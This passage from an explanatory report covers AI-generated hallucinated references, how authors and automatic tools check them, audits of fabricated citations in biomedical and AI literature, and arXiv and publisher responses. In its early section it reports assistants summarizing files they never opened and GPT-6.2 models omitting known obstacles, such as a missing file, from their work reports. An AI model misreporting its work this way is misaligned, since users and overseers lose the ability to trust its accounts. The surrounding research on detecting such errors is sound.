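The 17% to 33% for legal tools is a share of answers, while the 8% of quotations that medical authors get seriously wrong is a share of individual statements, so the figures can't be compared directly. If each answer had four cited statements, independent errors at the 8% rate would affect 28% of answers. The legal tools of 2024 were therefore not necessarily less accurate than medical authors. The figures don't show that they were equally accurate either, because law and medicine differ and the two sets of researchers defined errors differently.

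### Analyses of files the model never read

Sometimes the context window contains no source. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Claude, explains how this happens. An upload may fail, a PDF may be a scan with no readable text, a file may exceed the size limit, or a link may lead to a login page. If the software doesn't pass on an error message, the model receives a request to summarize "the attached report" and little else. It can still produce a plausible summary from the request, the file name and what such reports usually contain.

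Nothing in that summary is grounded in the file, but some of it may be right because annual reports resemble one another, as do contracts and clinical trials. A user who finds that one general statement matches the file might then trust the invented figures around it. The essay adds that a summary of an unread file makes a false claim about the model's work as well as about the document, because it implies that the model read the file.

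OpenAI ran a similar test in which it removed images from prompts but still asked about them. According to the essay, its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, and the later GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. The improvement is large, but both models are now old, and a missing image is only one way an input can fail.

An agent that gets an error message when it tries to open a file has that message in its context window, but it can still deliver a finished report without mentioning the error. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays its finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. They performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI's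 *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of a known obstacle. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

Claim-by-claim scoring can miss an undisclosed omission. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarize six interviews about a new rota, but the agent can't open the transcript from an employee who resigned over the rota. The agent writes that five employees welcomed the change and gives their reasons accurately, but doesn't mention the missing interview. The transcripts support every claim, so the summary scores 100%.

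## Drafting from sources and checking the draft

An author can write first and look for sources afterwards, or collect the sources first and have the assistant write from them. Writing first is riskier because the assistant has to find a reference to fit each sentence, and the models tested by Topaz and colleagues usually failed at this. Collecting the sources first doesn't prevent errors, but it gives the author a document to check each claim against.

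### Drafting from documents

The first step is to get the documents into the context window, by uploading them or having the assistant search a chosen collection. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends this for hospitals, because answers drawn from pre-approved sources contain fewer unsupported claims and show where each statement came from. This step can still fail, as it did in the legal research tools that Magesh and Surani tested. An upload can also fail without warning, so before drafting it is sensible to ask the assistant for a detail from the last pages of each file and compare it with the original.

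Next, ask the assistant to copy the supporting passage beside each claim. A link is not enough. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines whose citations fully supported only 51.5% of their sentences. A copied passage is quick to check, because the author can search the document for its exact words. If the words aren't there, the model may have invented the quotation, a fault that Rao and colleagues also describe. (A scanned PDF or a word split across two lines can defeat the search too, so look at the page before deciding.)

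A genuine passage can also mislead. In the earlier library survey example, the warning that the figures may be too high comes one sentence after the 61%, so copying only the sentence with the 61% would leave the warning out. The author has to read the text around the passage too.

The instructions should also allow "not found" as an answer. Naboulsi found that the opposite instruction, a demand for citations, led models to fabricate more of them. But a model can write "not found" about a passage that is there, especially in a long upload. It can also write "not found" about a file that never opened. A workable instruction therefore separates the two cases:

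> Use only the attached documents. After each claim, copy the sentence that supports it and give the page. If no document supports the claim, write "not found". If you could not open a document, name it.

The author can check the draft against each part of this request, but not against a general request for accuracy. In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, such a request usually made the output less accurate.

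### Copying references from a database

A reference's details are already in a database, so nobody needs to compose them. Rao and Callison-Burch measured how much it helps to fetch them from there. They had three models with web search write references in BibTeX, a text format that reference managers and typesetting programs can read. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. About eight details apply to each entry, so if errors were independent, only about 23% of entries would be entirely correct. The actual share was higher because several errors often fell in the same entry.

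Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the details and invented 1.8%. They did worst on issue numbers (72.0% correct) and DOIs (75.5%). They got the first author's surname right in about 91% of entries, and every author's surname right in about 80%.

The researchers' remedy is a small program called clibib. Given a DOI or a similar identifier, it fetches the record that the publisher deposited, without any language model taking part. They tried it in two ways:

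1. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call clibib while they searched the web. The share of correct details rose from 80.9% to 85.3%, but the models also spoiled 4.8% of the details they had previously got right.
2. All three models finished their entries first. The program then fetched the database record, and each model revised its entry against that record as a separate task. Correct details rose from 83.6% to 91.5% and fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, while the models spoiled only 0.8% of the details they had got right.

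Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that searching and revising work better as separate steps. The comparison is somewhat unequal, though, because with separate steps the program looked up each paper by the address or DOI already on file, whereas with combined steps the models had to find the identifier themselves. The answer key also came partly from the same record service, which may inflate both results. Still, an author who has the paper open can start from the DOI too, since it is usually on the first page.

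Database lookups can also fail. In the first arrangement, 11.1% returned nothing, as did 14.7% of those for the newest papers. Searching by title instead of by identifier often brings up the wrong work. The records can also be wrong. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found a reference list that credited a *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A.". The name seems to be a fragment of the credit for the illustrator, Pawel Jońca, which a program had recorded as the author's. It is safest to paste in the database record without letting the model retype it, and to compare it once with the paper's first page.

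### Does the work exist?

The first check on a finished draft is whether each cited work exists. For a web page, that means opening the link. Rao and colleagues tested the links in ten commercial products' answers to 100 research questions. Depending on the product, between 5% and 18% of links did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive, so the researchers concluded that those pages had probably never existed. Some may have existed but never been archived.

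Two of the products were deep research agents, and 16.2% of their links failed, compared with 6.8% for the products that ran a simpler search. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, and the two agents differed considerably.

| | Links that failed | Links that apparently never existed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's agent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's agent | 10.1% | 3.5% |
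| Eight simpler search products | 6.8% | 4.8% |

Most of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were to real pages that had since disappeared, and it invented addresses less often than the simpler products did on average. The study therefore doesn't show that agents in general invent more links. Google's agent gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report contained about 21 dead ones. Both companies have since released newer versions of their agents.

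The researchers also wrote a tool, urlhealth, that tests each link and looks for an archived copy if the page is missing. They let three models use it to correct their own answers to 435 expert questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures count only the links the tool confirmed as dead. It could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocks automated visits or requires payment. When the researchers opened a sample of such links in a real browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points to the final rates.

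How well the tool works also depends on the model using it. In a preliminary trial, the much smaller GPT-5-nano ran the check but kept generating addresses that had already failed, in one case for 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were dead.

A working link proves only that some page exists. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found that 29 carried an identifier that belonged to another work. For a journal article, the checker therefore has to open the DOI record and check that the title and authors match the reference. If there is no DOI, a search for the exact title usually shows whether the work exists, but indexes often omit real theses, workshop papers and technical reports.

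### Do the details match, and does the source support the sentence?

Rao and Callison-Burch found that when a model copied the details of the wrong paper, the author, venue and year tended to be wrong together. If all three match, the other details are unlikely to come from a different work. A coauthor could still be invented, so the checker should compare the whole author list.

The slowest part of checking a draft is confirming that each source supports the sentence that cites it. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) audits citations because technical statements are difficult to assess. Someone can look up a reference in a minute, but to judge the sentence that cites it, they have to find the relevant passage and compare the two claim by claim, as in faithfulness scoring. Rao and colleagues cite a program that attempts this, SemanticCite, which judges with 84%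 accuracy whether a source supports a citation, so about one verdict in six is wrong. The program also needs access to the source. A checker who can read only the abstract should limit the sentence to what the abstract says.

The last question is whether the argument needs the sentence. Even an unnecessary sentence requires a source, so deleting it makes the other checks unnecessary. In a draft with many references, it makes sense to ask this question first. A long list of sources is not a sign of reliability. On a larger set of expert questions, GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per answer and 8.5% of them failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 10.7 and 4.2% failed.

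Writers can get this step wrong by deleting the reference but keeping the unsupported claim. They can also delete too much. A sentence that limits a finding may look unnecessary, but removing it overstates the finding.

### What automatic checkers catch

Programs can do the first two checks much faster than a person. *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts the title, authors, venue and address of each reference from a PDF and compares them with references it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web and uses a language model to judge whether the results agree with the reference. In doubtful cases, it also searches scholarly databases. It does not compare the cited work with the sentence that cites it, though the paper's subtitle, *You Cited It, But Did You Read It?*, might suggest that it does.

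The researchers tested CiteAudit and several other systems on references from real manuscripts. Of these, 2,889 were correct and 467 were what the paper calls fakes, which in its usage include real works with wrong details. GPT-5.2 caught 366 of the 467, or 78%. It also flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 correct references, or 48%. (The first version of the paper gave 1,380, the figure in The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*.)

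Suppose an author checks a list of 50 references, of which one is fake. At these rates, the systems would perform as follows.

| System | Chance of catching the fake | Correct references flagged | Expected false alarms among the other 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% | 23 |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 7 |
| CiteAudit | 95% | 5% | 2 to 3 |

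The chance that a flagged reference is fake depends on the share of fakes in the list (*p*), the share of fakes that the system catches (*s*), and the share of correct references that it flags (*f*).

chance that a flag is right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If one reference in 50 is fake, *p* is 0.02, and a flag from GPT-5.2 is right only 3% of the time, hardly better than picking a reference at random. A flag from CiteAudit is right 27% of the time. In the test, three quarters of CiteAudit's flags were right because 14% of the references were fake. A checker's advertised precision is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on a list with few fakes.

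The false-alarm rates also vary with the material. Yuan and colleagues had a second test set, in which the 3,586 correct references came from clean bibliographic records and the fakes were deliberate alterations. GPT-5.2 flagged none of those correct references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, flagging 94% of them but only 26% of the correct references from real manuscripts. These two models' results differ sharply between the two sets, although the paper describes the results on the two sets as strongly consistent. CiteAudit's results have also changed between versions. In the first version it caught all 467 fakes with 100 false alarms, and in the current one it catches 444 with 149 false alarms. It performs best in both, but its makers designed the test.

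General assistants may not look anything up. Yuan and colleagues found that chatbots did not reliably run a verifiable search, even when explicitly told to. An assistant asked whether its references are real may therefore just answer from memory again.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, compared five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified every reference by hand and found problems in 33. RefChecker caught 32 of these but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. CheckIfExist did about the same, with 31 caught and 34 false alarms. Hallucinator caught 29 and raised 28 false alarms. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 of the problem references.

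The fifth tool, HalRef, flagged 24 of the 33 bad references (73%) and 53 of the good ones (75%), so its flags did not help tell bad references from good ones on this set. HalRef expects papers in the format of one family of conferences, which may be part of the reason. Three documents are too few to rank the tools, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from one document. But all five tools raised many false alarms, and Badalova and Mayr advise authors to check every flagged reference by hand.

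Flagged references are usually harmless. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education papers, found that most of the suspicious ones were mismatched records, valid variants or ordinary irregularities. An author who deletes every reference a checker flags will lose good sources. It is better to look up each flagged reference and spot-check the ones that passed, since every tool in these tests missed some bad ones.

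### An audit that flagged the wrong references

The first version of İlter's paper mistook a checker's false alarms for widespread fabrication. That version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced, which İlter took as evidence that invented references had become endemic. After a reader asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the failures, İlter re-examined the data. The corrected version, from November 2026, puts the fabrication rate at 0.14%.

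The program used in the first audit had read the references from PDF files, and extracting text from a PDF often loses the spaces. When a DOI ran straight into the web address after it, the program treated the two as one identifier, which did not work. In other cases it mistook fragments of tables and captions for references. It extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers.

For the second audit, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' typesetting files. The lists contained 9,281 references, and the program confirmed 8,645 of them. İlter judged the 326 most doubtful references individually, with help from Claude. Of the 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked, 13 were fabricated.

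The first audit flagged 939 references, none of which matched a fabricated reference in the source files. Most were real works, and 208 matched no reference in the files at all. The audit also missed all 13 fabrications, nine of which were in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

Most of the 13 would also get past a quick manual check. İlter calls nine of them *chimeric* because they combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. For example, one survey cites the Self-Refine paper by Madaan and colleagues with the correct identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who clicked on the identifier would reach a real paper about Self-Refine and might stop checking. A program that compared author lists flagged only two of the nine. For several others, the altered title no longer led to the real work, so the program had no author list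 to compare.

The 0.14% figure is uncertain. No second person checked the verdicts, and İlter settled 280 of the 326 without a separate search. Four references remain unresolved, but even if all four were fabricated, the rate would be only 0.19%. The papers also come from one field and a period of about four and a half months.

The correction offers two practical lessons. First, a checker should report "not found" separately from "not checked", because a database that fails to respond provides no evidence about the reference. Second, fabrications cluster. Two papers contained 11 of the 13, so an author who finds one in a draft should check the rest of the list by hand, whatever the software reports.

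Rates this low also make false alarms a bigger problem. If 14 in every 10,000 references are fabricated, even a checker as good as CiteAudit was in its own test would wrongly flag nearly 40 real references for each fabricated one it caught.

### Asking the same question several times

Many claims in a draft come with no reference to look up. For these, researchers have developed methods that estimate how uncertain the model was. The best known is semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The program puts the same question to the model several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "It opened in 1874" and "The opening was in 1874" count as one answer. It then calculates how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

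*H* = −Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>*

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose a model gives ten answers about when a town hall opened. If all ten give the same year, *H* is 0. If six give 1874, three give 1878 and one gives 1884, *H* is about 0.90. If all ten differ, *H* is about 2.30. A high *H* suggests that the model is guessing.

Farquhar and colleagues' method targets only the hallucinations they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so another attempt could easily produce a different one. Kalai's three wrong birthdays are a clear example. The method does not need an answer key or access to the model's internals, and in the original tests it detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities of individual tokens.

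Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY tested four models on seven kinds of task, usually with ten answers to each question. Among the questions that the models got wrong, the share for which all the answers were grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39% for ambiguous general-knowledge questions to 99% for summaries of financial texts. Semantic entropy is zero in all those cases, just as it is when the model consistently gives a correct answer.

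For GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, standard semantic entropy did about as well as chance on four of the seven tasks. The researchers scored each method by how often it rates a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, so chance would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on those four tasks and about 0.62 on the other three. Their version differs slightly from the original because it groups answers by numerical similarity instead of testing whether each implies the other. It might well group together two long summaries that differ in one figure, which could explain some of the 99%.

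Researchers have since tried to fill the gap with other methods. Some measure how similar the answers are instead of sorting them into groups. Others add the model's token probabilities, on the theory that a model may repeat a wrong answer and still give its words a lower probability. Pawar and colleagues tested 13 methods, including combinations of both signals. The best method for each task scored between 0.67 and 0.81 on GPT-5.4, but no method was best everywhere. Token probabilities also miss errors. When all the answers to a question agreed, between 21% and 56% of the wrong ones, depending on the task, looked more certain than a typical right one.

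Another obstacle is the computation needed to generate every answer several times. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes detectors called probes, which need less computation because they estimate the uncertainty from the model's internal state during a single answer. Probes need access to that state, which the makers of commercial assistants do not usually give.

A writer can run a rough check by hand by asking the assistant the same question in several new conversations. If the answers disagree, at most one of them is right, and the claim needs a source before it goes into the text. Agreement is much less informative, because a model that has learned the false claim that Curie discovered radioactivity will probably repeat it every time. Similarly, if a note gives the wrong year for Curie's chemistry prize, an assistant may include that year in every summary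 because it is copying the note faithfully.

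## What unchecked references have done to the scholarly record

A fabricated reference reaches print when neither the author nor anyone at the journal looks it up. In May 2026, two research teams published the largest counts of these references so far. Each count covered about 2.5 million papers, and both teams found a steep rise. One team found 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of biomedical papers. The other estimated that biomedical papers from August 2025 alone contained twice as many.

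### An estimate from titles that match nothing

The larger estimate comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from four collections. Three hold preprints (papers released before peer review): arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth is PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers, from which they took a random tenth.

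A program searched for each title in an index built from two scholarly databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, and the program searched again using more accurately extracted titles. That left 1.54% unmatched, and the researchers looked those up in Google Scholar.

Some of the references that still matched nothing were real, because databases miss some works and software garbles some titles. These errors predate ChatGPT, and the unmatched share stayed fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that earlier share as the normal error rate and attributed the excess to language models. If 1% of references matched nothing in 2022 and 1.3% do now, for example, they would estimate that 0.3% are hallucinated, but this method can't identify which ones.

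| Collection | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, though the method does not support such a precise number. Zhao and colleagues consider it conservative because they checked only titles, so they missed references with a real title but invented coauthors. They also accepted a title if several papers had cited it, which would let through a fake that other authors had copied.

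Most of the affected papers contain only a few such references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1. SSRN has more of the badly affected papers, and the share in which at least half the references matched nothing rose by 2 points there.

Papers with hallucinated references tend to come from small teams and less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. By 2025 these authors were publishing far more than before, and about as much as the others.

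Hallucinated references tend to credit researchers who are already prominent. Many list authors who don't seem to exist, but when the names belong to real researchers, those people have 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references, and more of them have male names. The real references in the same papers also favour prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that assistants recommend famous people's work in general, though inexperienced authors might cite famous people anyway.

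Checks before publication remove only some of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not check reference lists systematically. The rest are kept out mostly because the papers that moderators reject contain several times as many. The researchers also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions, so reviewers and copy editors had removed few of them. That figure does not account for fakes that journals keep out by rejecting whole papers.

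Journals may keep many problem references out of the published record. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) report that a checking tool from the company Grounded AI flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told them that the journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

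### References identified one at a time

Topaz and colleagues published the smaller count as a letter in *The Lancet*. They audited PubMed Central's open-access papers from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. Their program checked only references with a PubMed number, comparing the record for that number with the details printed in the paper. If the two disagreed and a series of filters did not account for the difference, the program searched four databases for the printed title. According to *Practical Neurology*, a reference with the wrong number but a real title counted as a reference error. A reference counted as fabricated only if its title appeared in none of the databases.

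The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), its precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven of its verdicts may be wrong. (Some accounts give the total as 4,406, with two digits swapped.)

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
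| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The figure for 2025 is an average over a year in which the rate was climbing, so the last step looks more sudden than it was. The rate was about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023, 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The rise had therefore slowed by early 2026, although seven weeks is too short a period to establish a trend.

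Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. The worst case that CIDRAP describes is a 2025 paper on a urinary surgery technique, in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. Each one fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because doctors and guideline writers use reviews in place of the original studies. The University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works, said in announcing the audit that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers by the time it took place.

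### Why the two counts are so far apart

The papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each. At a rate of 0.27%, 10,000 such papers would contain nearly 1,400 hallucinated references. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, about 1/27 as many.

Much of the gap probably comes from the requirement for a PubMed number. The audit left out the 23% of references that had none (HealthDay, 2026). An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so it could enter the audit only if a person or a program had attached another paper's number to it. Most fabricated references may therefore be among those that nobody checked. The filters, which were meant to avoid false accusations, will also have removed some real fabrications.

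Zhao and colleagues' method has the opposite weakness. Subtracting the earlier level removes errors that stay constant, but not errors that have grown since 2022. If authors now cite more very recent works that databases have not yet indexed, for instance, the method counts the increase as hallucination. İlter had to withdraw a rate of 17.0% for survey papers because faulty text extraction had produced most of it. Zhao and colleagues took more care over extraction and report consistent results from their sensitivity tests, but they did not confirm the excess by checking individual references.

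In *Nature*'s own investigation, Grounded AI's tool scored more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn from five large publishers, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. The references were genuine in 22, and the other 13 remained unclear. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate from the 65 to estimate that more than 110,000 of the year's roughly 7 million scholarly publications have such references.

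If each of the 65 publications contained one or two fabricated references, as most affected papers in the *Lancet* audit did, the rate would be roughly 160 to 325 per 10,000 publications. This is several times the *Lancet* rate and well below Zhao and colleagues' estimate. It is a minimum, because the journalists did not check the few hundred other publications that the tool had flagged as risky. The comparison is rough, since *Nature*'s sample covered all subjects. Still, it suggests that the *Lancet* count misses most fabricated references, though it can't show whether Zhao and colleagues' estimate is too high.

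### Conference papers checked by hand

Audits of single fields are smaller, which lets people check every suspicious reference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged 2,950 papers with references it could not match, and the researchers searched for those works themselves. They confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers. Of those 275, 154 came from the latest conference, EMNLP 2025, where they made up 3.7% of all papers.

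Sakai and colleagues also count a reference as hallucinated if it resembles a real paper but gets at least two important details wrong, so some of their cases are corrupted references. For anyone screening papers, several flagged references are much stronger evidence of hallucination than one, because software errors rarely affect several references in the same list. Only 5% of papers in which the program flagged a single reference contained a hallucinated one, compared with 77% of those in which it flagged four or more.

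*Testing Our Foundations*, the study of computing education, covers a longer period. It narrowed 113,588 references in papers published since 2021 to 464 candidates, searched for each one by hand, and confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

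The cited work did not exist in 13 of the 30 cases. The other 17 combined a real title with invented authors and sometimes a false venue or year. One cited a well-known paper on AI code generation with the correct DOI, but credited it to three prominent researchers who did not write it. Zhao and colleagues would have counted such a reference as sound because the title matches.

### Whether AI is the cause

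Nonexistent references are older than ChatGPT. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* describes commercial "paper mills" that have produced fictitious papers since the 1960s, often with invented references. But in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) write that they know of no published report of a researcher making up a citation and believe that it is quite rare. Both may be right if mills invented references in bulk while ordinary authors rarely did.

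Topaz and colleagues name paper mills as a possible cause of the recent rise in fabricated references. In their data, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers published in one surgical journal in 2025, which together had 15 fabricated references. But mills were growing long before the rise began. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* reports the share of cancer papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of retracted mill papers. In the most cited tenth of journals, that share was low in the early 2000s and passed 10% in 2022. Such gradual growth doesn't explain why fabricated references rose so steeply from mid-2024. Mills may have contributed to the rise by starting to use language models, but AI would still be the source of those references.

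Changes in indexing are another possible cause, because an archive that starts to include weaker journals will contain more bad references. This might explain part of the rise in PubMed Central, but it can't easily explain why rates rose in all four of Zhao and colleagues' collections, which cover different subjects and process their references differently.

More direct evidence points to language models. Within arXiv, the subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more hallucinated references. The correlation is only moderate (0.44), and subfields with many inexperienced authors might score high on both. But Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared individual papers. The computing education study applied the same procedure to papers from 2021 onwards, and every case it could confirm was from 2025 or 2026.

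The steep rise began in mid-2024, well over a year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the delay is hard to explain. Topaz and colleagues point to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a submission. That accounts for about half a year at most, and preprints, which appear within days or weeks, show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was the arrival of assistants that search the web and assemble citations for the user. Nobody has tested this, but if it is right, the rise began when assistants started to offer references unprompted rather than when people started using them to polish prose.

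Even if AI produced most of these references, a fabricated reference doesn't prove that the author who cited it used AI. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar listed a nonexistent 2024 conference paper on "distraction-based attack prompts". At least two papers cite it. Anyone who copied the entry from Google Scholar would have cited a fabricated work without using a chatbot, though they would still have cited a paper they had not read.

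The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who hunts for fabricated papers, received a notice that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited one of his papers. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. One of the article's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it had slipped in during drafting. The author also said the team had independently verified all of ChatGPT's suggestions, which can't be true of this one. The journal corrected the reference in March 2026.

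### Rules and penalties

arXiv has responded most publicly. Gault (2026) traces its rules back to late 2025, when it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science because of low-effort submissions written with AI. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, where previously an academic email address was enough.

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year submission ban for individual authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. According to 404 Media, such evidence includes hallucinated references and stray comments from the model, like an offer to revise a summary. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains that after the ban, a peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept an author's work before arXiv will take it. The Next Web reports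 that a first offence is enough, although a section chair has to confirm the decision and authors can appeal.

*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that experts approve of the ban but doubt that arXiv can police it at scale. CERN Courier (2026) reports that by July arXiv was using an algorithm to identify suspect papers and taking complaints from readers about papers it missed. The rule also fits some cases badly. An author who copied the nonexistent paper on attack prompts from Google Scholar would have a hallucinated reference in the list but would have had no language model output to check.

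On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every author to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit did not reduce the total at first. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) counts 42,000 new papers in October.

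Some conferences now screen submissions before review. For the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major AI conference, the company GPTZero ran more than 700,000 references through its software and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. The organizers told Naddaf and Quill that they had rejected every manuscript in which they found hallucinated references, but would not say how many. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes the computing education conferences, warns that it may retract papers over integrity problems caused by AI. One of its journals, *Transactions on Computing Education*, lists fabricated references as grounds for rejecting a submission without review.

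Journal publishers differ more. Naddaf and Quill asked several of them in early 2026 what they do about a hallucinated reference in a submission.

| Publisher or journal | Response |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | May reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
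| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects it and bars the authors from resubmitting the work |

The last of these is a Taylor & Francis journal, so an editor can hold authors to a stricter rule than the company that owns the journal does.

### Retraction or correction

Once a paper is in print, the publisher can correct the reference or retract the paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argued for retraction in a commentary alongside the *Lancet* letter. They said that authors take responsibility for everything in a paper, including the references, and that retractions would make other authors check theirs. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) collected several replies.

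Resnik thinks the decision to retract a paper should depend on how the paper uses the fabricated reference. Topaz agrees and would retract a paper in which 18 of 30 references are fabricated. Where one or two are incidental to the findings, Topaz considers a correction more proportionate and believes many such references are honest mistakes. Sakai and colleagues go further and argue that authors should face no penalty after publication, because a conference accepted their work for its substance and the error may have come from a database.

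The two sides also disagree about misconduct. In US research policy, misconduct means fabricating data, falsifying it or plagiarizing. Resnik and Hosseini point out that a citation is usually not data, but can be in a literature review or a study of citation patterns. A nonexistent study in a review of 30 studies changes the evidence, much as an invented patient would change a trial. They would treat this as data fabrication. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, adds that misconduct requires intent and that judging it is the job of the author's institution.

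The argument for weighing each case seems stronger as far as the findings go. A laboratory result doesn't become false because the introduction cites a nonexistent paper. But Bauchner and Rivara are right that the damage extends beyond one sentence. A fabricated reference shows that the authors cited at least one work without opening it, and readers can't tell how many others they treated the same way. A publisher that chooses correction should therefore check the whole reference list. It should also confirm the fabrication by hand, since at 91% precision automatic retraction would penalize some authors whose references are real.

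Publishers retract the worst cases. Tay mentions a machine learning book that Springer Nature withdrew because it could not verify 25 of the 46 references, and an article retracted after reports that 12 of its 14 references did not exist. Later writers who relied on that article's summary of the evidence now have an unsupported claim, even though the article they cited was real.

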